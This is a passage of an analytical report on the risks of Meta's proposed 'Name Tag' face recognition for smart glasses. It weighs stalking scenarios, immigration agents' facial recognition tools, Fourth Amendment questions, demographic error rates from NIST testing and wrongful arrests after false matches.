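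Refuge also describes how abusers find people who have fled. A survivor it calls Mina left her smartwatch behind, but her abuser traced her to emergency accommodation through the cloud accounts linked to it. A private investigator he had hired then found her at the next refuge, and the charity suspects the investigator also used tracking technology. When she went to the police, they told her there had been no crime because she had "not come to any harm".

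In the Forensic Focus interview *Emma Pickering, Head Of Technology-Facilitated Abuse And Economic Empowerment, Refuge*, Pickering lists other methods of tracking someone, such as monitoring phones, reading the locations attached to pictures on social media, and hiding AirTags. These all work from a distance, while a man wearing Name Tag glasses would have to be close enough to see the woman he was looking for.

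### Hate incidents against LGBTQ people

The signatories cite GLAAD (2025), an American media advocacy organisation, for a count of hate incidents against LGBTQ people. They copied some of the figures correctly and others incorrectly.

| April letter | GLAAD's count |
|---|---|
| "Dramatic increase" for "queer and trans people" | Total down 20% from the year before; incidents against trans people up 14% |
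| "Hate crime incidents" | Criminal and non-criminal acts |
| In 2024 | 1 May 2024 to 1 May 2025 |
| At least 84 injuries and 10 deaths | 84 injuries and 10 deaths |
| Over half targeted transgender and non-binary people | 485 of 932 incidents, or 52% |

The first error matters most. The signatories cite a GLAAD page whose title refers to a dramatic rise in *anti-trans* incidents, and they seem to have applied this to all anti-LGBTQ incidents. GLAAD presents the overall fall as a cause for hope, and Steinsiek's article is titled *GLAAD Tracks Decrease in Anti-LGBTQ+ Incidents*. Metro Weekly's *Anti-LGBTQ Incidents Spiked Nationwide in 2025* reports that GLAAD's count has since risen to 1,042 in the calendar year 2025, 5% more than in 2024, so the signatories could now correctly claim a modest increase.

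They also report that 75% of LGBTQ respondents in a survey of 7,000 people had seen harmful content increase since Meta loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025. The figure is accurate, but the survey recruited respondents through the mailing lists and social media of the campaign groups behind it. Its report, *More Hate, Fewer Protections* (Sherman, Toledo and Garfield, 2025), warns that the results are "not generalizable to all Meta users". UltraViolet, one of the groups behind the survey, signed the April letter.

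Although neither source is about glasses, together they support the view that many LGBTQ people would have reason to fear a stranger learning who they are. They can't show how often Name Tag would out anyone. That would depend on where the wearer was standing, because a name reveals little about someone's sexuality unless the wearer learns it somewhere like the door of a gay support group. In February, EPIC warned regulators about people being identified at support groups and clinics. Even glasses that recognized only the wearer's contacts could out someone this way, if the person at the door were a colleague the wearer only half remembered.

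### The precedent of Bluetooth trackers

Apple launched the AirTag, a small Bluetooth tag, in 2021 to help people find lost keys and bags. Nearby Apple devices pick up its signal and relay its position to the owner. A stalker can slip one into a victim's bag or car. Apple reportedly received more than 40,000 reports of stalking between April 2021 and April 2024, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied* (2026).

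*Security and Privacy Analysis of Tile's Location Tracking Protocol* (2025) cites research in which more than 40% of stalking victims had been tracked with location tags. That figure is alarming but hard to interpret, because a report isn't a confirmed case and many victims never find the tag. It also doesn't show what share of tag owners stalk anyone, since it covers only people who were stalked.

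Researchers in Darmstadt have the best data on attempts to detect trackers. Their paper *Please Unstalk Me* (Heinrich, Würsching and Hollick, 2024) combined an online survey of 5,253 people with data from an app that warns people about trackers moving with them. The app had more than 200,000 active installations and sent about 1,400 alarms a day, or roughly one for every 143 installations. Some alarms probably have harmless causes, such as a tag on a relative's keys. In *AirGuard* (2022), an earlier evaluation of an app for Android users, only five users reported where they had found a tracker. One was in a backpack and four were in or on cars.

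Apple responded by making an AirTag that travels with someone other than its owner send an alert after four to eight hours, instead of the original 72. The alerts now also reach people with other makes of phone, and engineers at Apple and Google have drafted a common standard for detecting unwanted trackers. But a stalker can remove the speaker that is meant to reveal an AirTag, and eBay sellers offer tags already silenced. Internal documents from a lawsuit show that Apple expected its safeguards to "deter as opposed to prevent malicious use". The company also conceded that it should have consulted domestic abuse organisations before shipping AirTags.

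That concession is the most useful part of the precedent for the coalition, which asks Meta to consult affected communities before it decides anything. The victims have made slow progress in holding Apple responsible. Mealey's *Judge Declines To Certify Class Of AirTag 'Stalking' Victims Suing Apple* (2026) reports that a federal judge declined in March 2026 to let them sue as nationwide classes. More than 30 people have since filed their own suits.

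Alerts may also do less than their makers hope. *Stop Following Me!* (Turk and Hutchings, 2024) describes an experiment with 91 participants, 40 of whom were given a tracker they could use to follow any of the others. Everyone knew they might be tracked and had an incentive to find the device, but they rarely used the anti-stalking features, and the features didn't help.

The comparison with AirTags is a better guide to how companies and stalkers behave than to the size of Name Tag's risk. A tracker gives its owner a location from far away. *I Tag, You Tag, Everybody Tags!* (2023) found that tags could pinpoint half of a victim's movements to within 10 metres after an hour's delay, though following someone in real time was less practical. Name Tag would give a name at close range, with no planted device for the victim to find. An AirTag has to broadcast a signal, which the victim's phone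 can detect, but a face lookup sends her nothing. Meta could notify people with accounts whenever a wearer's glasses identified them, but it has not proposed this, and the notice might arrive after the wearer had gone.

### An ex-partner who knows her face

How much Name Tag would add to these dangers depends on who is looking for whom. This section compares two versions of it with what someone can already do using a phone and a commercial face search such as PimEyes. The contacts-only version uses either Bosworth's gallery or one built from Meta connections, and the other version uses a gallery of public accounts.

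A man whose former partner has moved away to escape him may know her name and face but not her address. If she is in front of him, he has already found her and can recognize her without the glasses. He can also upload an old photograph of her to a face search from home and perhaps find her on a new employer's staff page.

The contacts-only version would help him mainly by recognizing her when he hadn't noticed her. If the glasses scanned continuously, as Meta's super sensing prototype might, they could pick her out on a crowded platform while he was looking at the departures board. An app that kept unmatched faces, like the one WIRED examined, might also tell him later when he had passed her. But relying on chance encounters is a poor way to find someone who could be anywhere in the country, and a man set on finding her would probably do better with the methods Pickering lists.

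If the glasses matched faces against public accounts, a stalker might not even have to meet his victim. Suppose she has opened a public Instagram account under a new surname. He could look at an old photograph of her through the glasses and might get the new name. A commercial face search engine may not have indexed that account, but Meta runs Instagram. Liveness detection, which checks that the camera is seeing a person and not a photograph, could block this if Meta included it and it worked.

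### A stranger on a train

A man interested in a woman sitting opposite him could already photograph her with his phone, though she might notice, and run the picture through a face search. The Harvard students showed that ordinary Ray-Ban Metas can be used to take the picture discreetly, but few people go to the trouble of photographing a stranger and searching for her face.

If the glasses could identify only the wearer's contacts, they would not name a woman who isn't one of them. The main risk to her would be the filming that the glasses already allow.

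The public-account version would help him a great deal. If she had a public profile with clear pictures of her face, he could have her name and account before the next stop, without special software or a visible phone. Her recent posts might show where she works or which gym she uses. Stilinovic says a social media handle is riskier to give away than a phone number, because a woman can block a number but strangers anywhere can find a handle. UltraViolet makes a similar argument about stalkers identifying people in everyday places, and it is persuasive for this version of the feature.

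She could protect herself by making her Instagram account private, if Meta then removed her from the gallery. But women who use Instagram to sell things or look for work would then be hiding their posts from potential customers and employers who don't already follow them.

### An acquaintance of the abuser

A woman called Anna has left a violent husband, moved to another city and started calling herself Claire. At a friend's birthday party she meets her husband's cousin, who saw her twice, years ago, when her hair was long. He thinks she looks familiar but can't place her.

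Without the glasses, she has a fair chance of not being identified that evening. The cousin could photograph her and run a face search, or send the picture to her husband, but only if he already suspected something. Most people who meet someone vaguely familiar at a party don't look into it.

Glasses that recognize only the wearer's contacts could still identify Anna to the cousin, just as Bosworth wants them to identify people at a cocktail party. The gallery would include her if it came from Facebook and he had never removed her as a friend, or if it came from people he had met and he had worn the glasses at one of their earlier meetings. He would then learn that Claire is Anna. He might know nothing about the abuse, and he could endanger her by mentioning to his family that he had run into her.

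The version that best protects the woman on the train could therefore expose the woman who fled. Rules against misuse would not help her, because the cousin hasn't misused anything. Closing her old Facebook account before she fled might remove her from a gallery that Meta controlled, but it would not remove a faceprint from the cousin's phone. A permission rule would give her more control, but she would have to remember everyone who had ever asked her for permission.

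The public-account version would add a danger if her old profile were still public, because any wearer's glasses could then show the name Anna, even if the wearer had never met her husband. If her only public account were under the name Claire, the glasses would show only the name she had given, unless Meta also used pictures that other people had labelled.

A survivor hiding from her husband can't tell which of his relatives own the glasses, and as the glasses become common, it gets harder to assume that none do. But nobody has published figures on how often acquaintances recognise survivors in hiding, with or without technology, so the danger could be common or rare.

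### Measuring the risk

The size of the risk depends heavily on what share of wearers would use Name Tag to pursue somebody, which nobody knows. If one in 10,000 wearers of the 7 million pairs sold in 2025 did so in a given year, there would be about 700 victims. If one in 100 did, there would be 70,000. The evidence on filming and trackers doesn't rule out either figure.

The incident reports that the coalition asked Meta to publish would help narrow this range, even though they concern glasses without face recognition. Meta could release them without names, noting in each whether the wearer knew the victim, whether he filmed or followed her, and, most usefully, how he learned who she was. If most wearers in the reports already knew their victims, the public-account version would add less risk than the coalition fears. If many had filmed strangers and later got their names from commenters,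 it would let such men identify strangers faster.

Meta's reports would still undercount harassment, because a woman can't complain about a video she never finds. The tampering estimate the company gave Capelouto is no substitute, because it leaves out harassers who didn't tamper with the recording light.

Charities could fill part of the gap by recording how abusers find survivors who have moved, and whether someone else recognised the survivor first. A few dozen cases like Anna's in a year would be a strong argument against even the contacts-only version. If charities found almost none among several thousand survivors who had moved, that would suggest that permission rules and an easy way to withdraw consent were enough.

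Researchers could adapt Turk and Hutchings's experiment to measure how much difference the glasses make. They could recruit 200 volunteers who agreed to let the others identify them, and divide them into three groups. One group would get phones with a commercial face search, one would get glasses that recognise only their contacts, and one would get glasses with a gallery of all the volunteers' public profiles. Over two weeks, the researchers would record how many strangers each group named, how long it took, and how often the strangers noticed. This would measure how easily people can identify strangers, not whether they intend to stalk them. If the phone group did nearly as well as the group with the full gallery, Meta's remark that "some products already exist" would be a much better defence than it is now.

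## Would immigration agents and police use it?

Immigration agents, unlike most stalkers, already carry phones that can identify a stranger from their face. So how much the coalition's warning about government agents matters depends on whether agents would wear Meta's glasses on duty, as some have, and on what they could learn from Name Tag that they can't from their own software.

### Agents in Meta glasses

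On 30 June 2025 a CBP agent wore Meta's glasses to a raid outside a Home Depot in Los Angeles. 404 Media revealed this in *A CBP Agent Wore Meta Smart Glasses to an Immigration Raid*, which the April signatories cite. Its reporters verified photographs and videos of the agent but could not confirm that he had recorded anything. Meta had no contract with CBP, so he was probably wearing his own pair, though CBP might have been trying out the technology informally. Biometric Update's *CBP's body worn camera rules collide with consumer AI glasses* suggests he might have been using them only as sunglasses.

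Later sightings are harder to explain that way. 404 Media's *Border Patrol Agent Recorded Raid with Meta’s Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* reports that an agent wore Ray-Ban Metas with the recording light on at a raid in Charlotte, North Carolina. CBP replied that it does not let employees use personal recording devices and has no arrangement with Meta. Gioino (2026), in *DHS wants to build AI smart glasses using the facial recognition tech*, reports that Border Patrol agents in Evanston, Illinois, also filmed protesters with the light on. She reports sightings in at least six states. None of these accounts describes an agent using the glasses to identify anyone.

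In an August 2026 memo, ICE told its staff not to wear Meta glasses at work. Engadget's *ICE agents can't wear Meta glasses while they work, official memo warns* quotes the memo as saying such glasses "could unintentionally capture, record, or transmit sensitive information". The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs both ICE and CBP, said it had always barred personally owned body-worn cameras. Meta had not said publicly whether it considered the glasses suitable for law enforcement.

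The memo is decent evidence that ICE does not want to depend on Meta's product, but much weaker evidence that agents won't wear the glasses on duty, because CBP already had a rule against personal recording devices when its agent filmed the Charlotte raid.

### What agents already have

ICE and CBP have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify since June 2025. An agent photographs a face or takes contactless fingerprints, and the app searches government records. According to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, it can return a name, date of birth, nationality and "alien" number, and whether an immigration judge has ordered the person's deportation. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reports that NEC supplies the matching software and that the pictures come from passports, visas, criminal justice databases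 and other sources. Gioino also lists state driving licence records.

ICE's own manuals gave the size of the gallery as 200 million images, while Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) found more than 1.2 billion in the databases the app draws on. The two figures may cover different sets of databases, and one traveller can appear in many pictures. Both are far larger than the 10 million faceprints that the software licence for Meta's prototype allowed.

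According to a DHS privacy document quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, ICE gives people no chance to decline a scan, agents may scan anyone regardless of citizenship, and the department keeps the photographs for 15 years even if they match nothing. This retention resembles the pending folder in Meta's deleted code, except that the government holds the photographs and has said how long it will keep them.

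Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in January 2026, alleging that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times. That would be roughly 450 scans a day over the app's first seven months. In a separate suit, EPIC and three people who had watched immigration agents at work accuse the department of secretly collecting records on protesters and observers. EPIC's *Complaint* (2026) describes agents in Minneapolis who scanned observers' faces with Mobile Fortify and told them they would be added to a database. It also quotes a January 2026 memo telling agents there to "capture all images, license plates, identifications" and general information on "agitators" and protesters.

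ICE has conceded part of these allegations. In an April 2026 letter to a congressman, which EPIC quotes, the agency said it collects "essential biographic and biometric information" to identify people its agents engage with, including some it does not arrest. In the same letter, ICE denied keeping a database of citizens who protest against it. Senator Edward Markey's office (2026) pointed out in July that ICE also admits collecting information on people it "reasonably believed" to be involved in possible crimes or to threaten officers' safety. A database of such people could include many protesters, even if ICE does not call it a protester database.

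*ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that ICE plans to give potentially more than a thousand local police agencies an app that checks a person's immigration status by scanning their face. Some officers already had access by June, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026).

### The government's own glasses

In its fiscal 2027 budget request, DHS asked for $7.5 million for a group of immigration enforcement technologies, including prototype smart glasses that would give agents "biometric identification capabilities in the field". An official confirmed to 404 Media that ICE was exploring glasses that would work alongside Mobile Fortify.

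Matthew Elliston, an assistant director of ICE, told a conference in May 2026 that the agency had been "toying with the idea" of wearable devices that verify identity and was still looking for a vendor. FedScoop's *White House pressing ICE for updates on wearable identity verification technology* reported that the White House was asking him for weekly updates. The budget allows one year for the project, with delivery by September 2027. A DHS spokesperson said no funds had been committed, and did not directly answer when asked whether anyone had assessed the project's effects on privacy.

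Ten Democratic senators, led by Markey and Merkley, told DHS on 14 May to abandon the plan. In their letter, published by Senator Edward Markey's office (2026), they argued that an officer wearing the glasses could covertly scan thousands of faces a day and pick out journalists or critics for detention. They asked for answers by 4 June on bystanders' consent, how long DHS would keep the data, and the outside companies involved. They also complained that DHS had given no meaningful reply to their earlier letters about Mobile Fortify and other surveillance tools.

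Republicans in the House have shown less concern. Carlos Gimenez, a Florida Republican on the Homeland Security Committee, said there was "no expectation of privacy when you're in the street". On 10 June the House Appropriations Committee approved the department's funding bill by 34 votes to 27, after rejecting, by 33 to 28, an amendment to stop ICE collecting biometrics from citizens exercising their First Amendment rights, which cover speech and protest. None of the motions in the committee's *Full Committee Votes* (2026) mentions the glasses. Cutting the $7.5 million might not have ended the project, because Congress had already given ICE and Border Patrol three years of separate funding, as Legis1 notes. In August, Engadget was still reporting that ICE hoped to have the glasses by the following year.

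The proposal supports the coalition's belief that agents want face recognition in eyewear. It also weakens the link to Meta. A department with its own glasses would have less use for a consumer pair, and Meta could meet all six of the coalition's demands without affecting the government's project.

### What Name Tag would add

The government's gallery is built from official records, so someone who crossed the border undetected and has never applied for a visa or been fingerprinted may not be in it. The same person may well have a public Instagram account. With the public-account version of Name Tag, an agent could get a name, or at least a username, and then look through the account for a workplace or relatives. But the agent would not learn from Instagram whether the person was in the country lawfully. The coalition's warning about automated targeting of immigrants better describes Mobile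 Fortify, which does return immigration status.

Using the glasses on protesters would help agents in a different way. DHS can already name a citizen who has a passport, but her Instagram account might show things her passport record doesn't, such as whom she marches with or that she organises a tenants' union. An agent who already has her name can usually find a public account by searching for it, so the glasses would mostly save time. They would help more with people who post under a nickname.

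Even with Bosworth's version, which looks harmless by comparison, an agent could tell the glasses to remember each observer who filmed a raid. The glasses would then alert the agent whenever one of those people turned up again, creating a private watchlist on a personal phone. ICE says it treats information its agents record in these encounters as an official government record. A court or a congressional committee can at least ask for such records, but wouldn't know to ask for an agent's private list.

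Ordinary-looking frames would help agents less at a raid than the coalition implies. People tend to assume that armed agents in camouflage are recording them, and bystanders noticed the glasses in Los Angeles and Charlotte. The frames would help a plain-clothes officer much more in a crowd, where holding a phone up to each face would be conspicuous. The advantage would also be greater if the glasses scanned continuously. In one day, a hundred agents who each scanned a thousand faces would match seven months of Mobile Fortify's alleged use.

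Agents might also use personal glasses to avoid their agency's rules, but fewer rules now restrict face recognition. A 2023 DHS directive barred staff from using the technology to target people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or for indiscriminate monitoring. According to EPIC, the department rescinded the directive in February 2025. An agent who can openly scan a protester with an official app has little reason to do it secretly with personal glasses.

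Name Tag would add rather little today for agents who have Mobile Fortify, but that could change. Under a bill from Markey and others, the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, neither ICE nor CBP could use face recognition. The bill had not left committee by May. If it passed, or if a court restricted Mobile Fortify, Name Tag could become the easiest way for an agent to keep using face recognition. The ban would presumably cover the glasses too, but a supervisor would struggle to detect a lookup on an agent's own pair. Name Tag would be more useful to police officers who have no such app, and to any agent or officer who lost access to official tools.

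### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. The April signatories say police could co-opt the feature, "circumventing the Fourth Amendment", but they don't explain how. The usual argument is that the amendment restrains officials, not private people or companies, so police could get information from a wearer or Meta that they might have needed a warrant to gather themselves.

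An agent who wears the glasses on duty is acting for the government, no matter who paid for them, so a lookup with Name Tag should face the same constitutional test as one with Mobile Fortify.

It is unclear how much that test protects. In *United States v. Dionisio* (1973), the Supreme Court remarked that nobody can reasonably expect that "his face will be a mystery to the world", which suggests that looking at a face in public is not a search. But in *Brown v. Texas* (1979), it held that police need reasonable suspicion to stop a person and demand identification. Face recognition lets police learn a person's name without stopping them, and the Court has not decided whether that is a search.

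*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) is the protesters' best precedent. Police had obtained months of a suspect's phone location records. The Court held that the government generally needs a warrant for a week or more of such records, even though a phone company holds them, because they reveal so much about a person's life. It called the ruling narrow and said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras. A lawyer could argue that identifying the same woman at ten demonstrations is more like tracking her phone than glancing at her face, but the government would answer that she showed her face in public each time.

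The coalition's argument is stronger if a private wearer identifies people. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a parcel company opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents. The Court held that the agents needed no warrant to look at what the employees had already uncovered. By the same logic, a wearer who supported deportations could identify people outside a church and send ICE the list. If ICE had asked the wearer to do it, a court could treat the wearer as its agent and apply the Fourth Amendment. It is less clear whether a court would do so if ICE had only encouraged the public to send in tips.

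Agencies can also get data from companies. EPIC says the DHS system behind Mobile Fortify takes in information from commercial data aggregators, and the House committee voted 34 to 28 against barring agencies from using such data on Americans. Bosworth's design would help here because Meta would have no gallery to hand over. It would help less if the phone kept unmatched faces, as Meta's deleted code would have done. The wearer could give the phone to the police, and bystanders whose faces were stored on it would probably have no right to object, since courts treat Fourth Amendment rights as personal.

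Mass-market sales could also weaken constitutional limits on police use of the glasses, a concern the signatories do not mention. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court ruled that police had searched a home by pointing a thermal imager at it, partly because the device was "not in general public use". The case was about a home, not a street, but if millions of people wore glasses that identified strangers, the government could more easily argue that nobody expects to be anonymous in public.

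The two lawsuits described above probably won't settle any of this. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*, Illinois and Chicago rely on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states, and on limits to the agencies' authority. EPIC relies on the First Amendment and on the Privacy Act, a 1974 law that restricts the records federal agencies may keep about people's speech and protest.

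### Would it discourage protest?

The signatories also expect agents' use of the glasses to deter protest. Nicole Cleland, one of EPIC's fellow plaintiffs, describes a similar deterrent effect without the glasses. She was following what she took to be immigration agents' cars near Minneapolis in January 2026 when a Border Patrol agent walked up, addressed her by name and said he had "facial recognition". Three days later the government revoked her membership of a fast-track scheme for airport travellers, and she stopped observing agents.

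Her account shows how being named can frighten someone, but not how much face recognition added to the fear. The agent had also threatened to arrest her, and she says she stopped because of that threat. He may have learned her name from her number plate. Observers in Minnesota report that agents they were following led them back to the observers' own homes, a practice known locally as being "driven home by ICE", and agents could have found those addresses from number plates alone. Despite the surveillance, thousands of people gathered in Minneapolis after a federal agent killed Renee Good, an observer, that same month.

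The best study of face recognition and protest is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. It combined records of Chinese local governments' purchases of the technology with data on unrest, and found that officials bought more after unrest and that the purchases reduced later unrest. This is evidence that the technology can suppress protest, but the study can't show how much of the reduction came from fear and how much from police finding and stopping organisers. Chinese protesters also face punishments that American ones mostly don't.

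It also concerns systems that governments bought and ran. Nobody seems to have measured whether people stay away from demonstrations because a stranger in the crowd might be wearing glasses that can identify them by name. The effect could be larger than that of a police camera, because protesters can't tell who is watching. It could also be negligible, since most of them already post pictures of themselves at the march. Protesters probably have more to fear from DHS agents with Mobile Fortify than they would from Name Tag.

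### What Meta could disclose

The coalition's two demands for disclosure about Meta's dealings with law enforcement are directly relevant to these questions. CBP's denial of an arrangement with Meta applies only to CBP at the time of the denial. It doesn't rule out talks between Meta and ICE, a local police force, or whoever builds the government's glasses.

Officials may also pressure Meta. *Ill. Judge Sides With ICE Trackers In Meta Censorship Case* (Hanson, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge in Illinois ruled for the creators of a Facebook group and a phone app that track ICE operations. The creators had accused US officials of coercing Meta and Apple into disabling their content, and the judge found that the government had probably violated their First Amendment rights. The case is not about glasses, but it is a good reason for the disclosures to include government demands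 as well as Meta's sales pitches.

A useful disclosure would list each agency, the date, what the agency wanted and what Meta did, along with the number of legal orders for data from the glasses. If Meta had offered Name Tag to ICE, or agreed to supply matches, the coalition's warning would no longer be speculative. If Meta had refused every request for either, the remaining danger would be agents misusing their own glasses, which DHS knows more about than Meta does. The department could say how many agents it has disciplined for wearing them, and whether the one in Charlotte was among them.

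## How often would the glasses name the wrong person?

The glasses could also give agents and ordinary wearers the wrong name. In the letter published by the ACLU of Massachusetts, the April signatories claim that face recognition misidentifies Black and East Asian people more often than white people. They refer to "numerous studies" but cite only one, a 2019 report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body that tests face recognition software.

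### The 2019 report

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US mugshots, visa photographs, and photographs taken for immigration benefit applications or at border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race, so the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute for race in the other images.

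Most of the algorithms produced far more false matches for some groups than for others, often 10 times as many and sometimes more than 100 times. In the application photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rate, and Black and Asian people also had high rates. False matches were more common among women than men, and among children and old people than the middle-aged. Missed matches varied much less between groups, usually by a factor of less than 3.

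The signatories therefore describe the main finding fairly, but they leave out two exceptions. Several algorithms developed in China produced few false matches on East Asian faces, and some highly accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches between groups. The report gives good reason to suspect that Meta's software would be biased, but only a test of that software could show whether it is.

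### Newer results

Accuracy has improved a great deal since then. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* says errors in NIST's tests have roughly halved every two years. In March 2026 the best system for comparing two mugshots missed about one true match in 500 when set to allow one false match in a million. *Face Recognition*, a set of slides by Grother (2026), the first author of the 2019 report, also charts "broad durable gains" by Rank One Computing, whose software Meta used in its prototype.

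The gap in error rates between demographic groups has lasted longer. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the top algorithm's false match rate as of March 2025 was about 1 in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about 1 in 50 for West African women over 65. Across the ten best algorithms, the rate was on average 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as high for women as for men.

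NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that each comparison behind these figures involves two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. The 1 in 50 is therefore the chance of confusing two elderly West African women, not of confusing one of them with a random stranger. The Federation adds that estimates for such narrow groups are noisy and that mislabelled photographs can inflate them. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation that his firm sees racial gaps of only about 1.5 times in practice.

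Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* says the top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences between groups. This claim is hard to reconcile with the Federation's numbers, unless it refers to a different ranking. NIST tests one-to-one comparison and gallery searches separately, and some search algorithms do more than repeat the one-to-one comparison many times.

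### Faces seen by moving glasses

NIST measures those false match rates on high-quality portraits of people facing the camera. At a party, the glasses would capture faces in profile, in shadow or partly hidden, and many would be far enough away to fill only a small part of the picture.

The software would miss more people in such pictures. When the best mugshot system compared pictures from a kiosk with visa photographs, it missed about one true match in 30, the Federation reports, and even a kiosk is a fairly easy setting. NIST also warns that a camera can cause more misses if it underexposes dark skin or is at the wrong height for very tall or short people, and the height of a camera in glasses can't be adjusted for each person.

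Poor pictures can also cause more false matches. Grother shows that both kinds of error rise as a head turns away from the camera, and that a face only 32 by 24 pixels can get a high match score against another person's. A threshold that works well on portraits might therefore produce many wrong names for faces across a room. Meta could make the app ignore faces that are too small or turned too far away, but the glasses would then name fewer people.

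The newest algorithms work surprisingly well on faces photographed from awkward angles. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people, and recent algorithms ranked it first even when the search photograph showed him turned fully sideways. They still failed on some harder pictures. The demonstration used only one man's face, and we can infer little from it about how often the software would give a wrong name to someone who isn't in the gallery.

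Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, with higher rates in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities. Staff confronted customers and searched an 11-year-old girl, and the FTC later banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years. Rite Aid used poor photographs, trained its staff badly and relied on software that is now old, so its error rate would be a bad guide to Name Tag's. But its cameras, like the glasses, checked passers-by who mostly weren't in the gallery, and any match for someone who isn't in the gallery is false.

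### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are illustrative, because Meta hasn't published an error rate. Suppose the software confuses two different people once in a million comparisons, which is roughly the rate Apple claims for unlocking a phone with Face ID. Suppose also that the wearer has 500 contacts in the gallery and sees 200 other people a day, and that comparisons are independent, so one error makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a given passer-by matches somebody in the gallery is then

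1 − (1 − 0.000001)^500 ≈ 0.0005

or 1 in 2,000. With 200 faces a day, the wearer would get about 0.1 false matches, or one every ten days. Few wearers would mind that. But if 7 million people wore the glasses, they would get about 700,000 false matches a day between them.

With a gallery of 100 million public accounts and the same threshold, each face would produce about 100 false candidates. To get back to one false candidate per 2,000 faces, Meta would have to raise the threshold until the software confused two people only once in 200 billion comparisons. The software would then miss more of the people it should recognise.

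The best search systems produce fewer than one false match per million comparisons, at least with good photographs. The Federation describes one that searched 1.6 million mugshots and returned a false match in about 1 search in 300, or roughly one per 530 million comparisons, while missing about 1 true match in 2,000. The last row of the table applies this false match rate to the larger gallery.

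| Gallery | Errors per comparison | False candidates per face | False candidates per wearer per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 contacts | 1 in 1 million | 0.0005 | 0.1 |
| 100 million accounts | 1 in 1 million | 100 | 20,000 |
| 100 million accounts | 1 in 530 million | 0.19 | 38 |

Even at the better rate, a wearer would get dozens of wrong names a day. Grother notes that some algorithms' false matches stay roughly constant as the gallery grows, so those algorithms might name the wrong person less often.

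Real comparisons aren't independent. If a contact has an identical twin who works in the wearer's building, the glasses might give the twin the contact's name every morning. Such repeated errors wouldn't change the average number of errors if the one-in-a-million rate held for the people a wearer meets. But that rate is probably too low for them, because they are often similar in age and background to the wearer's friends, and the software most often confuses people who are similar in those ways.

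Grother gives an example with a gallery of 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The software confuses members of the first group with each other once in 100,000 comparisons, and members of the second once in 10 million. Searching for 1,000 people from each group who aren't in the gallery produces about 200 false matches for the first and 8 for the second, even though the first group is only a fifth of the gallery. An elderly Nigerian woman who wore the glasses to church could have a similar problem. If she had 500 contacts and the error rate among the people there were a hundred times higher than in the first calculation, she would get ten false matches a day.

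At a party, a wrong name is usually just embarrassing. It would matter more to a blind wearer, who can't see the mistake and might tell the wrong person something private before hearing their voice.

### Wrongful arrests

The worst documented harms from false matches have come from police work. In April 2026 Yu and Wessler of the ACLU listed 14 people whom American police had wrongfully arrested after relying on incorrect face recognition results. Two later reports describe cases that aren't on the list. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) covers Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2024 over a bad cheque. Payne's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes a 38-year-old man in Jacksonville, whom Payne calls "Nick".

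That makes at least 16 known cases by early December 2026. Other counts differ, partly because nobody keeps an official one. The Federation knew of at least nine in March. In June, Biometric Update described Robert Dillon's case as the fifteenth, although the ACLU had already included him in its count of 14.

In many of these cases, police could have caught the software's error with basic checks. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail for bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had emailed a picture of the suspect to a mailing list, someone on the list ran it through face recognition, and detectives decided that Williams looked like the woman in the picture. In at least seven other cases, according to Yu and Wessler, police showed witnesses a photo line-up that included the person the software had picked, and the witnesses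 tended to choose the lookalike.

Dillon's case also shows how people can misread a match score. Biometric Update reports that the system returned a "93 percent match" for him. The chance that he was the suspect also depended on how many similar faces were in the gallery and whether the real suspect was in it, so a similarity score of 93% didn't mean a 93% chance. If Name Tag displayed a percentage beside each name, wearers would probably mistake it for the chance that the name was right.

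Most of the people in the known cases are Black, though Dillon and Kimberlee Williams are white. The pattern fits NIST's results, but it would also appear if police searched for Black suspects more often or used galleries that contained more Black people. The cases also don't give an error rate. New York police alone made 2,878 arrests after face recognition searches in the first five years they used it, and some wrongful arrests elsewhere have probably never become known, since police don't always disclose that they used the software.

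None of the accounts of these cases mentions smart glasses. The closest parallel is the case of Jason Killinger. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026) reports that Reno police arrested him in 2023 after a casino's face recognition system matched him. A shop guard using Name Tag could pass a wrong name to police in much the same way. In November 2026 the judge in Osorio's case held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". That ruling should make police more careful, but it wouldn't stop a wearer from posting the wrong person's name under a video.

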